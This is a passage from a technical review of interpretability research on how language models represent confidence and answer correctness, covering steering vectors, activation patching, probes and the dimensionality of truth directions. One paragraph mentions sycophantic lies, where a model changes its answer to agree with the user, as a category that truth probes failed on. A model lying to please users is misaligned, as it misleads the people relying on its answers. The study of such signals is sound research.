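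Zhao and colleagues replaced or shifted each layer's output as a single vector. That vector is the sum of all the layer's neurons' contributions, so intervening on it can't distinguish a large change in one neuron from small changes in thousands that shift the output in the same way. Ablating neurons within the layer, starting with those that contribute most to the shift, could distinguish the two. The results still count against the simplest single-neuron account, because several layers had an effect of their own.

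The circuit's effect depends little on whether the answer is correct. In Qwen, substituting the correct answer lowered the confidence measure by 8.50, while substituting a different wrong answer of the same type lowered it by 7.71 and identified the same ten components. Even an irrelevant answer, such as "board game" for someone's occupation, lowered it by 8.68. The circuit seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, which fits Kumaran's view of stated confidence as readiness to commit.

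It is also only part of the system. In some cases, substituting the correct answer raised confidence instead. Repeating the search on those cases turned up ten components, mostly of a different kind (attention heads), and none of them were among the original ten.

Steering the ten components reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, the expected calibration error fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. Low calibration error is weak evidence that a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, because a model that always stated its overall accuracy would have an error of zero. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the confidence ratings without changing the model, reduced Llama's error to 0.008. The gains from steering therefore show that these components affect how high the ratings are, but not that the components estimate accuracy.

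### From steering a behaviour to finding its representation

Adding a direction can be enough to change a model's confidence even if the model doesn't represent confidence along that direction. Suppose later layers read confidence by projecting the residual stream onto a unit vector u. Adding a vector v changes the projection by v · u, so all vectors with the same v · u have the same effect on it. If u is (1, 0, 0), adding either (1, 0, 0) or (1, 2, −1) raises the projection by 1, although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.41. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, there are 4,095 independent ways to change v without changing the projection, although some of them would disturb other computations.

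The problem also arises in practice. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quite different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour in two models and for five traits. The vectors still worked reliably, so the result casts doubt on what researchers infer from steering but not on its use.

Steering can also change a cause of doubt instead of the doubt itself. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), adding an ambiguity vector made a model describe a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth as slightly ambiguous, and subtracting it made the model call the question clear. Similarly, stimulating neurons that respond to motion in monkeys changed how the animals bet, but nobody concluded that those neurons represent confidence. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*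 (2026), amplifying 20 sparse autoencoder features at once also made answers less certain.

Vectors built from different contrasts may also give different directions. Ji and colleagues compared questions that led to confident answers with questions that led to refusals, Miao and Ungar compared prompts, and Zhao and colleagues compared a model's own answer with a substitute. Kumaran and colleagues ruled out one confound by checking that the answers behind their confidence vectors contained no hedging words. They also found that steering worked only at certain tokens.

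Successful steering shows that the difference between confident and doubtful cases is consistent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of examples point in the same direction. If the confidence directions for different topics were unrelated, a vector from TriviaQA should have little effect on PopQA, and one from maths problems should have little effect on trivia. The transfer between question sets is therefore better evidence for a common direction than the steering curves are.

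To test whether a model needs the direction, researchers would have to erase it:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

Erasing a direction r sets the projection onto r to zero for every input. Ji and colleagues describe removing the uncertainty direction, but they subtract a fixed amount of it, which makes the model sound more confident while leaving the differences between questions in place. If the model's hedging no longer varied with the question after erasing the uncertainty direction, but still varied after erasing random directions, the model would depend on the uncertainty direction for that variation. If the hedging still varied after erasing the uncertainty direction, the model would have other ways to represent its uncertainty.

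## Confidence stored just after the answer in Gemma 3 27B

When a model states its confidence in an answer, it could work out that confidence when asked or retrieve something it computed while processing the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested both possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They found that much of the information behind the stated confidence is already present at the first token after the answer.

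### Two hypotheses and the tokens that separate them

Under the *just-in-time* hypothesis, the model computes confidence only when the prompt asks for a rating, by looking back at the question and answer. Under the *cached retrieval* hypothesis, it evaluates the answer automatically, stores the result and retrieves it later.

The main prompt contained a TriviaQA question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a newline, and instructions to choose one of ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The experiments compared four tokens:

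- the colon just before the answer, where the model would start to produce it
- the newline just after the answer
- the token after that newline, as a control
- the final colon of the prompt, where the model produces its rating

Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so activations at the newline can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes after it. If those activations carry a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed that signal without being asked.

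In these experiments, Gemma read its answer in the prompt instead of writing it. Kumaran and colleagues point out that the activations would be the same either way, but this is true only if all the earlier text is the same. Gemma had originally written the answers under a different prompt, which began with the confidence instructions. Strictly, then, the results show that a confidence signal forms automatically when Gemma reads an answer labelled as its own.

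### Steering, patching and ablation

To make a steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activations for 25 "No chance" answers from those for 25 "Almost certain" answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. They added it at one token and one layer at a time, scaled to 6% or 15% of the length of a typical activation.

Steering changed the ratings most in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon, an order that is consistent with cached retrieval. Steering had no effect at the control token or at the colon before the answer. It did change the ratings at the last token of the answer, but that result is harder to interpret because the token also carries part of the answer's content.

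The weaker push kept activations within the natural range, but the stronger one did not, although Kumaran and colleagues say that their interventions did. After the stronger push, the cosine between the steered and original activations at the newline was 0.992 to 0.994, while about 95% of natural pairs had a cosine above 0.998. General disruption is still unlikely to explain the effect on the ratings, because the same push moved the control token's activations about as far without changing the ratings.

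The patching experiment tested whether the newline alone could restore a lost rating. The researchers replaced the answer's input embeddings with averages, which reduced confident ratings to the lowest class. They then put back the original activations at one token and layer. The measure was

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted)

Restoring the activations at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the control token recovered −1.4%. For example, if the original rating was 0.85 and the corrupted one 0.05, a 24.3% recovery would raise the rating to about 0.24. Restoring the activations at the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all the lost confidence, as expected, because the model computes the rating directly from them.

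Replacing the newline's activations with their average only partly disrupted the confidence ratings, and the effect was again strongest around layer 25. One likely reason is that the signal can still get through when only a single layer is ablated. Later tokens may already have received it in earlier layers, and attention in the following layers can copy it from the answer to the newline again.

### Swapping activations between questions

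The newline might store the content of the answer instead of confidence in it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the newline's activations for one question with those from another question of similar length. In some swaps the two questions' confidence ratings were both high or both low, and in others they differed.

Swapping in activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar ratings, and they peaked at layer 26. Swaps at the control token had no such effect.

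The newline therefore carries something that tracks confidence and has the same effect on unrelated questions. The experiment doesn't fully rule out that this is just content that correlates with confidence, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that it can't be. For example, the newline could store how obscure the topic is. Low-confidence questions would tend to have obscure topics, so swapping in their activations would lower the rating without transferring any judgement of the answer. Choosing donor questions with equally obscure topics but different ratings would help to distinguish confidence from topic obscurity.

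### Tracing the route

The researchers then blocked attention between chosen tokens to see how the signal travels. They used the original long prompt and a short one that asked for a number from 0 to 9. Blocking the final colon's attention to the control token changed about 10% of ratings, which is the baseline.

| Prompt | Blocked attention | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Long | From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
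| Long | From the final colon to the newline | No more than baseline |
| Long | From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| Long | The same, but the newline keeps its access | 20% |
| Long | From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% |
| Long | The same, but the newline keeps its access | 40% |
| Short | From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10% |
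| Short | From the final colon to the newline | About 21% |
| Short | From the newline to the answer | About 20% |

In the short prompt, blocking the newline's access to the answer mattered most in layers 22 to 28, and blocking the final colon's access to the newline mattered most in layers 30 to 36. The signal seems to travel from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon. In the long prompt, the more than one hundred instruction tokens between the newline and the final colon probably relay the signal when the direct route is blocked.

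The share of ratings that changed, 21%, is only about 11 percentage points above baseline. The tests that left the newline's access intact are stronger evidence that the newline stores confidence. When only the newline could read the last answer token, the share of changed ratings fell from 50% to 20%.

The final colon doesn't need to attend to the question or answer, which Kumaran and colleagues say rules out just-in-time computation. But the instruction tokens also come after the answer, and the model could evaluate the answer at some of them once the prompt has mentioned confidence. When only the newline could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed, so other tokens probably contribute. The paper describes cached retrieval as the dominant route, not the only one.

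### What the stored signal contains

On a *first-order* account, a stated confidence rating is a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer. The researchers tested this with six measures of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

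The log-probabilities came from the run in which Gemma wrote its answers, while the ratings and activations came from a later run. This mismatch doesn't explain the weak relationship, because the mean log-probability explained less of the variance in ratings from the earlier run (4.9%) than in those from the later one (8.4%).

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as *second-order*, meaning that a separate process evaluates the answer after the model produces it. Their other main evidence comes from the colon just before the answer, where a first-order signal should be strongest. Steering, patching and ablation at the colon had no effect on the rating. A probe there explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 75% for a probe at the newline in the same analysis.

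This is good evidence against a simple readout of token probabilities, but not against every first-order account. For example, a signal that tracked semantic entropy could explain the ratings better than token probabilities do, without evaluating the chosen answer. Comparing the two would test this. The 38% figure also comes from layer 40, well after the layers where steering at the newline worked best, so it doesn't directly measure the information that determines the rating.

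A richer signal is not necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than mean log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The additional information may concern something other than whether the answer is correct.

Kumaran's later work on Gemma 4 suggests that the signal just after the answer might reflect readiness to commit more than accuracy, since activations there predicted abstention far better than correctness. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had chosen an answer, did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. Most of the signal therefore appears after the answer, as a second-order account predicts.

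### Shared circuits for answers and uncertainty

Other evidence seems to point towards a first-order account. In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce its answers also produce its uncertainty. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions.

Researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and recorded how many were right. They trained a probe to predict that proportion from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know".

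The team removed whole attention or MLP layers one at a time by setting their output to zero. Removing layers that mattered for accuracy also tended to change the probe's output. The changes in accuracy and probe output matched better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but a simple rule that equated them explained a median of only 33% of the variance. Removing random sets of layers gave similar results.

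In a more precise test, the researchers erased the subject of a question, such as a person's name, and restored the original activations at one place at a time. In most cases, how much each restoration recovered the probe's output explained more than 60% of the variance in how much it recovered the right answer. In one exception, a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the probe's estimate of how likely the model was to know it.

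Teplica and colleagues conclude that a model's uncertainty about facts may come mainly from its question-answering process rather than from separate reasoning about uncertainty. Removing a whole layer is an imprecise test of this, because it can damage almost any information in the last layer. They acknowledge that removing an early or late MLP layer sometimes left a model unable to write coherent text. A probe for something unrelated to correctness, such as the topic of the question, would show how much of the match comes from general damage.

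The two sets of results concern different quantities, so they don't directly conflict. The P(IK) probe estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly, while the signal at the newline concerns a particular answer it has already given. A model could be unlikely to answer a question correctly but still detect that a lucky guess is right. Teplica and colleagues did not study stated confidence.

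The interventions also differ, because removing a layer everywhere can change both the answer and the uncertainty, while an intervention at the newline can't change an answer already in the text. The Gemma experiments therefore separate accuracy from confidence by design. Two signals can also depend on the same layer but use different neurons or directions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up from Kumaran's group, the probe for P(IK) and the probe for the model's verdict on its answer were almost perpendicular.

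The two papers disagree about interpretation, since one calls uncertainty a by-product of answering and the other describes a separate evaluation. Both could be right about the signal they measured. Researchers could test this directly by removing the same layers and measuring P(IK), stated confidence and accuracy together in one model.

### Deciding whether to answer

In another follow-up, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the group gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four options and a fifth option to abstain. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

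This result is less surprising given how the researchers built and applied the steering vector. They contrasted questions with large and small gaps between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. They then applied the vector at the token where the model makes its choice, so it may have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining (option five). A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the other options. But the measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining, so it comes close to measuring the choice itself.

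The accuracy figures also suggest that steering changed whether Gemma answered a question largely regardless of whether it could answer correctly. When steered furthest toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered furthest toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the questions it answered in the first case were also among those it answered in the second, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so the ones it had skipped were only slightly harder.

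In this study, a probe just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with about 20% in the TriviaQA experiments. It also explained 58% of the variance in confidence based on the options' probabilities. The signal is probably stronger here because the questions are multiple-choice, so the model has already processed the possible answers and can compare them before choosing. Probes at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost nothing. The confidence signal in Gemma therefore seems to appear once there is an answer to evaluate, which isn't always just after the model answers.

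### Detecting and correcting errors

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tested whether the signal at the newline also helps a model notice mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions, judged whether each answer was correct, and then could revise it. It marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision.

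A purely first-order system can conclude that its best answer is probably wrong if that answer has a probability of only 0.3. The paper therefore goes too far in arguing that such a system could not detect its own errors because it always chooses the answer it considers most probable. The stronger evidence comes from the wrong answers alone. Among these, mean log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74.

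A probe at the newline predicted the verdict on wrong answers even better, with an AUROC of 0.96, although the request for a verdict came later in the prompt. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe also weakly predicted whether the new answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.61. A combination of log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than chance. In Qwen 2.5 7B the corresponding figures were 0.68 and 0.58.

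The researchers also intervened on the signal, measuring error detection with d′, which is zero when a model approves right and wrong answers equally often. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline's activations at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. The recovery for stated confidence was much smaller, at 24.3%, although the tasks and measures differ.

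### Copies across tokens, unknown neurons

Restoring the newline rescues error detection, but ablating it alone has no measurable effect. The last token of the answer seems to provide a backup. At layer 27, ablating that token reduced d′ from 1.20 to 0.82, and ablating both tokens reduced it to 0.31. A researcher who ablated only the newline would have wrongly concluded that it carried no information the model could use.

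Kumaran and colleagues found more redundancy in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Patching and swapping activations at the newline changed its stated confidence, but ablating the newline did not. Probes decoded confidence better as the reasoning went on, and at its last token they did about as well as at the newline. The signal can probably reach the final colon directly from the reasoning. Magistral chose "Almost certain" about 92% of the time, which limited how large some of the effects could be.

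The results for stated confidence were more consistent in models that answered without reasoning. The newline also mattered in Gemma with numerical ratings, maths problems and multiple-choice exam questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, where steering had a weaker effect.

Many tokens carry information about confidence that has no detectable effect on the rating. In Gemma, probes could decode confidence at the control token just after the newline, where steering, patching and ablation had no effect. Later tokens may receive copies of the signal that the model never uses.

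This redundancy is across tokens, rather than across neurons as in a population code. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a single MLP neuron could write the same confidence signal at the last answer token, at the newline and throughout the reasoning. Ablating one token would then have little effect, even though ablating that neuron at every token would remove the signal. A single neuron could also explain redundancy across layers, because the residual stream carries its output forward to later layers.

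The interventions can't distinguish these cases because each one changes the whole residual stream. A swap in Gemma, for example, replaces all 5,376 coordinates. The attention-blocking tests show which tokens exchange information, but the researchers did not identify the attention heads that carry it.

As with the circuit for overconfidence, ablating individual neurons could show whether a few neurons or thousands write the confidence signal. Researchers could start with the MLP neurons in layers 21 to 25 that contribute most along the confidence direction at the newline, but they would have to ablate these neurons at every token.

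## How many dimensions correctness and uncertainty occupy

The Gemma experiments changed the whole residual stream at one token, so they showed where the confidence signal is but not how many of the stream's dimensions carry it. Cho and colleagues studied this question for a related signal, which tracks whether an answer in the prompt is correct, and found that two to eight dimensions were enough. This small number doesn't by itself support the single-neuron account, because even one dimension can draw on every unit in a layer.

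### A few dimensions in eleven models

The researchers used 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. They paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with right and wrong answers and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each answer. On new questions, a linear probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC ranging from 0.80 for GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

They used partial least squares to count dimensions. This method first finds the direction whose projection has the highest covariance with the right/wrong labels, which runs from one class average to the other. It then removes what that direction explains and repeats the search on the rest. They trained new probes on the first 1 to 32 of these directions. The table shows the AUROC for six of the models.

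| Model | 1 dimension | Best number of dimensions | 32 dimensions | Main probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.847 | 0.895 (4) | 0.813 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.814 | 0.873 (8) | 0.810 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5) | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 | 0.95 |

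Extra directions can lower a probe's score even if they carry part of the signal. With about a thousand training examples, each added direction also lets the probe fit chance patterns, and a weak signal may not make up for that. Cho and colleagues assume otherwise when they take the decline after the peak as evidence that the signal has few dimensions. The main probe also scored higher than the best subspace in nine of the 11 models, by up to 0.07, so some of the signal may lie outside these few dimensions.

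The best number of dimensions also depends on the set-up. In a second sweep on Qwen2-7B, it was 12 for TruthfulQA instead of 5. It was 3 for SciQ (science questions), 5 for FEVER (claims to fact-check) and 2 for CommonsenseQA.

A peak at five dimensions doesn't mean there are five separate signals. A linear probe in a five-dimensional subspace adds up five projections with fixed weights, so its output still depends on a single direction. The extra dimensions may only help it cancel noise. In the earlier example, one coordinate equals confidence plus topic and another equals topic alone. The class averages differ only along the first coordinate, but subtracting the second removes the topic, so both dimensions are useful even though there is only one confidence signal.

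### Why two averages are enough

Within an eight-dimensional subspace, Cho and colleagues averaged the activations for right answers and for wrong answers, then classified each new answer by whichever average was nearer. This rule is much simpler than a trained probe, but its AUROC was within about 0.02 of the probe's in all nine models they tested.

The rule works because comparing the two squared distances cancels everything except a dot product:

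‖x − μ_W‖² − ‖x − μ_R‖² = 2x · (μ_R − μ_W) + constant

A difference-of-means probe is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. If the two sets of activations form round clouds of the same size, they differ only in position, and no other rule can separate them better.

The data roughly fit this picture. In Qwen2-7B, allowing each class its own shape raised the AUROC by only 0.01. Splitting each class into two clusters lowered it by 0.024, and splitting each into three lowered it by 0.013. Estimating the averages also takes few labels. In GPT-2, the rule had an AUROC of 0.69 with 25 labelled answers and 0.78 with 200.

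The projection into the subspace raised the AUROC by about 0.06 on average. The scale of the coordinates also affected the AUROC. In GPT-2's raw activations, a few coordinates with very large values dominate the distances, and the AUROC was 0.47. Rescaling each coordinate raised it to 0.72.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a bigger gap across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Projecting onto the difference between averages gave an AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a regularised linear probe. A method that corrects for correlated noise reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. Each classifier uses a single direction, so the gap depends on which direction is chosen and doesn't show how many dimensions the signal has.

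### What steering, erasure and alignment search can show

Cho and colleagues also ran three kinds of intervention. They point out that only one of these says anything about the number of dimensions.

To steer the model, the team found a direction from 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added it to every token at one layer while the model answered the other 617. The table shows how many percentage points lower the error rate was with the strongest push towards "correct" than with the strongest push in the opposite direction.

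| Model | Correctness direction | Random direction | Perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 9.1 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 9.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.0 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | −3.1 | −4.5 |

The paper's abstract gives the 9.1-point shift for six models, but that shift applies only to the two Qwen2 models. In Gemma, both control directions changed the error rate more than the correctness direction did, but with the opposite sign. The scoring was also crude, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with TruthfulQA's right answers than with its wrong ones. The Qwen results are good evidence that pushing along the correctness direction can affect answers, but they can't show how many other directions would also work.

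The researchers then erased one direction from stored activations in five models, using a method that searches for the direction whose removal most reduces a linear probe's performance. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the subspace is necessary for detecting correctness.

This result is weak evidence about the number of dimensions, because removing one direction is always enough to produce it. Removing the difference between the two class averages makes them identical, and the best-fitting linear probe then ignores the activations. This is true whether one neuron or ten thousand produced the difference. Lee and colleagues' similar result, a fall to 0.499, has the same explanation.

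A second method removed the probe's weight vector, trained a new probe and repeated this 32 times. The AUROC was still 0.72 to 0.75 in the three larger models. This doesn't prove that the signal has many dimensions either. In the two-coordinate example, where the probe's weights are (1, −1), removing that direction leaves both coordinates equal to topic plus half of confidence. A new probe can therefore still detect confidence, though less well.

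**Distributed alignment search.** This method learns k perpendicular directions and swaps only the part of an activation that lies along them. If a is the activation for a right answer, b is the one for a wrong answer, and the columns of R are the k directions, the result is

a′ = a + RRᵀ(b − a)

For example, if a is (3, 1), b is (−2, 4) and the only direction is (1, 0), then a′ is (−2, 1). Training adjusts R so that the swap changes a prediction from "right" to "wrong". Repeating the training with different values of k shows how many dimensions must be swapped to change the prediction.

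Across five models, the best k was between one and five, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal's causal rank is at most five. But going from one dimension to the best k raised the AUROC by no more than 0.011, so these results hardly distinguish one dimension from five. The researchers also made the swaps in stored activations and took the prediction from a classifier trained alongside R, not from the language model. The search therefore shows that a classifier needs only a few dimensions. To bound the number that the model uses, they would have to put the swapped activations back into the running model and check whether its answers changed.

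### One dimension, thousands of coordinates

A one-dimensional signal can involve every coordinate. If its direction is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, projecting onto that direction captures the whole signal, but each coordinate contributes 1/4,096 of the direction's squared length.

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the correctness signal is closer to being spread across many coordinates than to being held in one. Their models have 3,584 to 4,096 coordinates, which the researchers call neurons. A probe that used all of them had an AUROC of about 0.95, while one that used 100 chosen at random had an AUROC of 0.840. The best 50 coordinates reached 0.896 and the best 200 reached 0.933. When the researchers repeated the selection on five overlapping parts of the data, only four of the top 20 coordinates appeared every time.

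The population account predicts this pattern for coordinates, but the pattern doesn't show whether the signal comes from one MLP neuron or many, because a single neuron with evenly spread output weights could write all of it.

### Reading an answer and writing one

In most of these experiments, the model processed answers it had not generated. Cho and colleagues compared their nearest-average rule with P(True), the probability that the model outputs "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2-7B.

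| Method | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Nearest average | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The internal signal is far better than P(True) only on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will probably say "yes" when asked whether it is true. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model internally represents the misconception as false, because the nearest-average rule was trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers and may have learned what misconceptions tend to look like. P(True) had no such training. The paper rules out answer length as an explanation (AUROC 0.54). Its paraphrase test is weaker evidence, because the paraphrases mostly added openings such as "Simply put" and left the answer's wording unchanged.

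Detection was much worse on answers the model produced itself, which are the ones that matter for confidence. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC in Qwen2-7B was 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for the model's own. In a small test on Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues found no transfer from supplied answers to the model's own. A probe trained and tested on supplied TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.943. But a simpler detector, the difference between the averages for right and wrong supplied answers, had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, which is no better than chance. A model's own wrong answers are usually ones it rated as likely, so they should be harder to recognise than wrong answers from a dataset.

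Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on three small models' answers to TriviaQA questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to classify whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers each appeared equally often with both words, so the answer's length or style alone could not predict the correct classification.

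Nonlinear probes did better than linear ones in Gemma-2-2B, with an AUROC of 0.759 against 0.711. Bhandari and colleagues take this to mean that a single direction misses some of the signal. But the task is an exclusive-or problem, so the probe has to combine the answer's correctness with the added word. A linear probe can do this only if the model has already combined them, so it could fail even if correctness lies along one direction. The researchers acknowledge that their nonlinear probes may be computing the exclusive-or themselves.

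They also found that the signal seemed to need more dimensions on unfamiliar material. They kept only the directions along which Gemma's activations varied most and retrained the probe on these. With 64 directions, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell only from 0.759 to 0.719. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, it held steady down to 256 directions but fell from 0.653 to 0.585 with 64, and with 16 it was no better than chance. The signal itself could still have far fewer than 256 dimensions, because the method ranks directions by overall variation and not by relevance to correctness, so a single useful direction could have small components along hundreds of them.

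### Transfer between datasets

A direction that works on one dataset may fail on another. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. They then trained on three of the four datasets at a time and tested on the one left out. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Model | TruthfulQA | Other sets, after training on TruthfulQA | Other sets, after joint training |
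|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

A dense signal therefore doesn't guarantee good transfer, and these probes had much the same trouble as the sparse H-Neuron detectors. Joint training brought AUROCs back to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models but barely helped the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models are smaller and not instruction-tuned, so either difference could explain this.

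The success of joint training suggests that the datasets share part of the signal. If their correctness directions were unrelated, combining three of them would not help with a fourth. But some of the gain may come from similar formats, because TruthfulQA differs from the other datasets and joint training adds ones that may resemble the test set more closely. Training on SciQ alone and testing on CommonsenseQA would help show how much diversity in the training data matters.

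Lee and colleagues argue that different datasets involve different types of error. The directions from their three datasets had an average cosine of 0.12, but when they split TruthfulQA by subject, the two halves had a cosine of 0.85. This high agreement shows that the directions are not just noise. However, the two halves also share the way TruthfulQA's wrong answers were written, so the differences between datasets could come from how the wrong answers were written rather than from the type of error.

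### Different weights, similar scores

Even perpendicular probes can give the same scores. For example, if two coordinates always have the same value, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) score every input identically.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used a measure that takes this into account:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

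Here w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In Llama-3.3-70B, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close match is not very surprising, since a probe whose scores closely track those of a successful probe must also do well. But the match does show that nearly perpendicular weights don't imply separate signals.

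Ying and colleagues studied truthfulness across statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others, but mostly failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, with AUROCs of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the types together worked on every one. The team concludes that there are both general and specialised truth directions.

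The general direction may matter less to the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specialised directions increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general one reduced it. Both effects were small, averaging +0.05 and −0.07 in log-probability.

Wording alone probably doesn't explain all successful transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines an experiment in which probes were trained on number comparisons and then classified statements about Spanish translations with 97% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the words was 49% accurate.

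Truth may need a second dimension partly because of negation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards. A direction built from both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same reversal in layers 4 to 10 of a model, but good transfer from affirmative to negated statements in the middle layers. The early layers may represent whether the words in a statement belong together, and the later ones whether the whole statement is true.

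A single direction also works less well on mixed material. On a set of obscure facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.854 for a full probe. When TruthfulQA statements were added, the single direction fell to 0.638 and the full probe to 0.841. The number of dimensions researchers find therefore depends partly on how varied their test material is.

### One kind of uncertainty or several

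All of this concerns whether an answer or statement is true. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) looked for signals of uncertainty before the model answers. They trained linear probes on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to predict whether the model's answer would be right, using a separate probe for each of 16 datasets, from trivia to programming.

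Most probes beat chance on their own dataset but scored close to chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the probe directions were close to perpendicular to one another. The main exceptions were probes for related tasks. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, probes trained on any of three sets of maths word problems worked on all three.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. The transfer results support this better than the cosines do, but they allow the same alternative explanation as the H-Neuron results. Each probe may have learned what makes a question hard in its own dataset, such as long sums in maths or obscure names in trivia.

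*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) reports a more general signal. The researchers measured the model's output uncertainty from its logits for the options in factual multiple-choice questions, then found the associated directions in the residual stream. These directions generalized to other datasets, to stated confidence, and to decisions about whether to delegate a question. Steering along them changed how the model delegated.

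Ablating the directions had weaker and more selective effects. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary. The population account would predict this if other directions carry similar information, but backup copies of a more localised signal could produce the same result.

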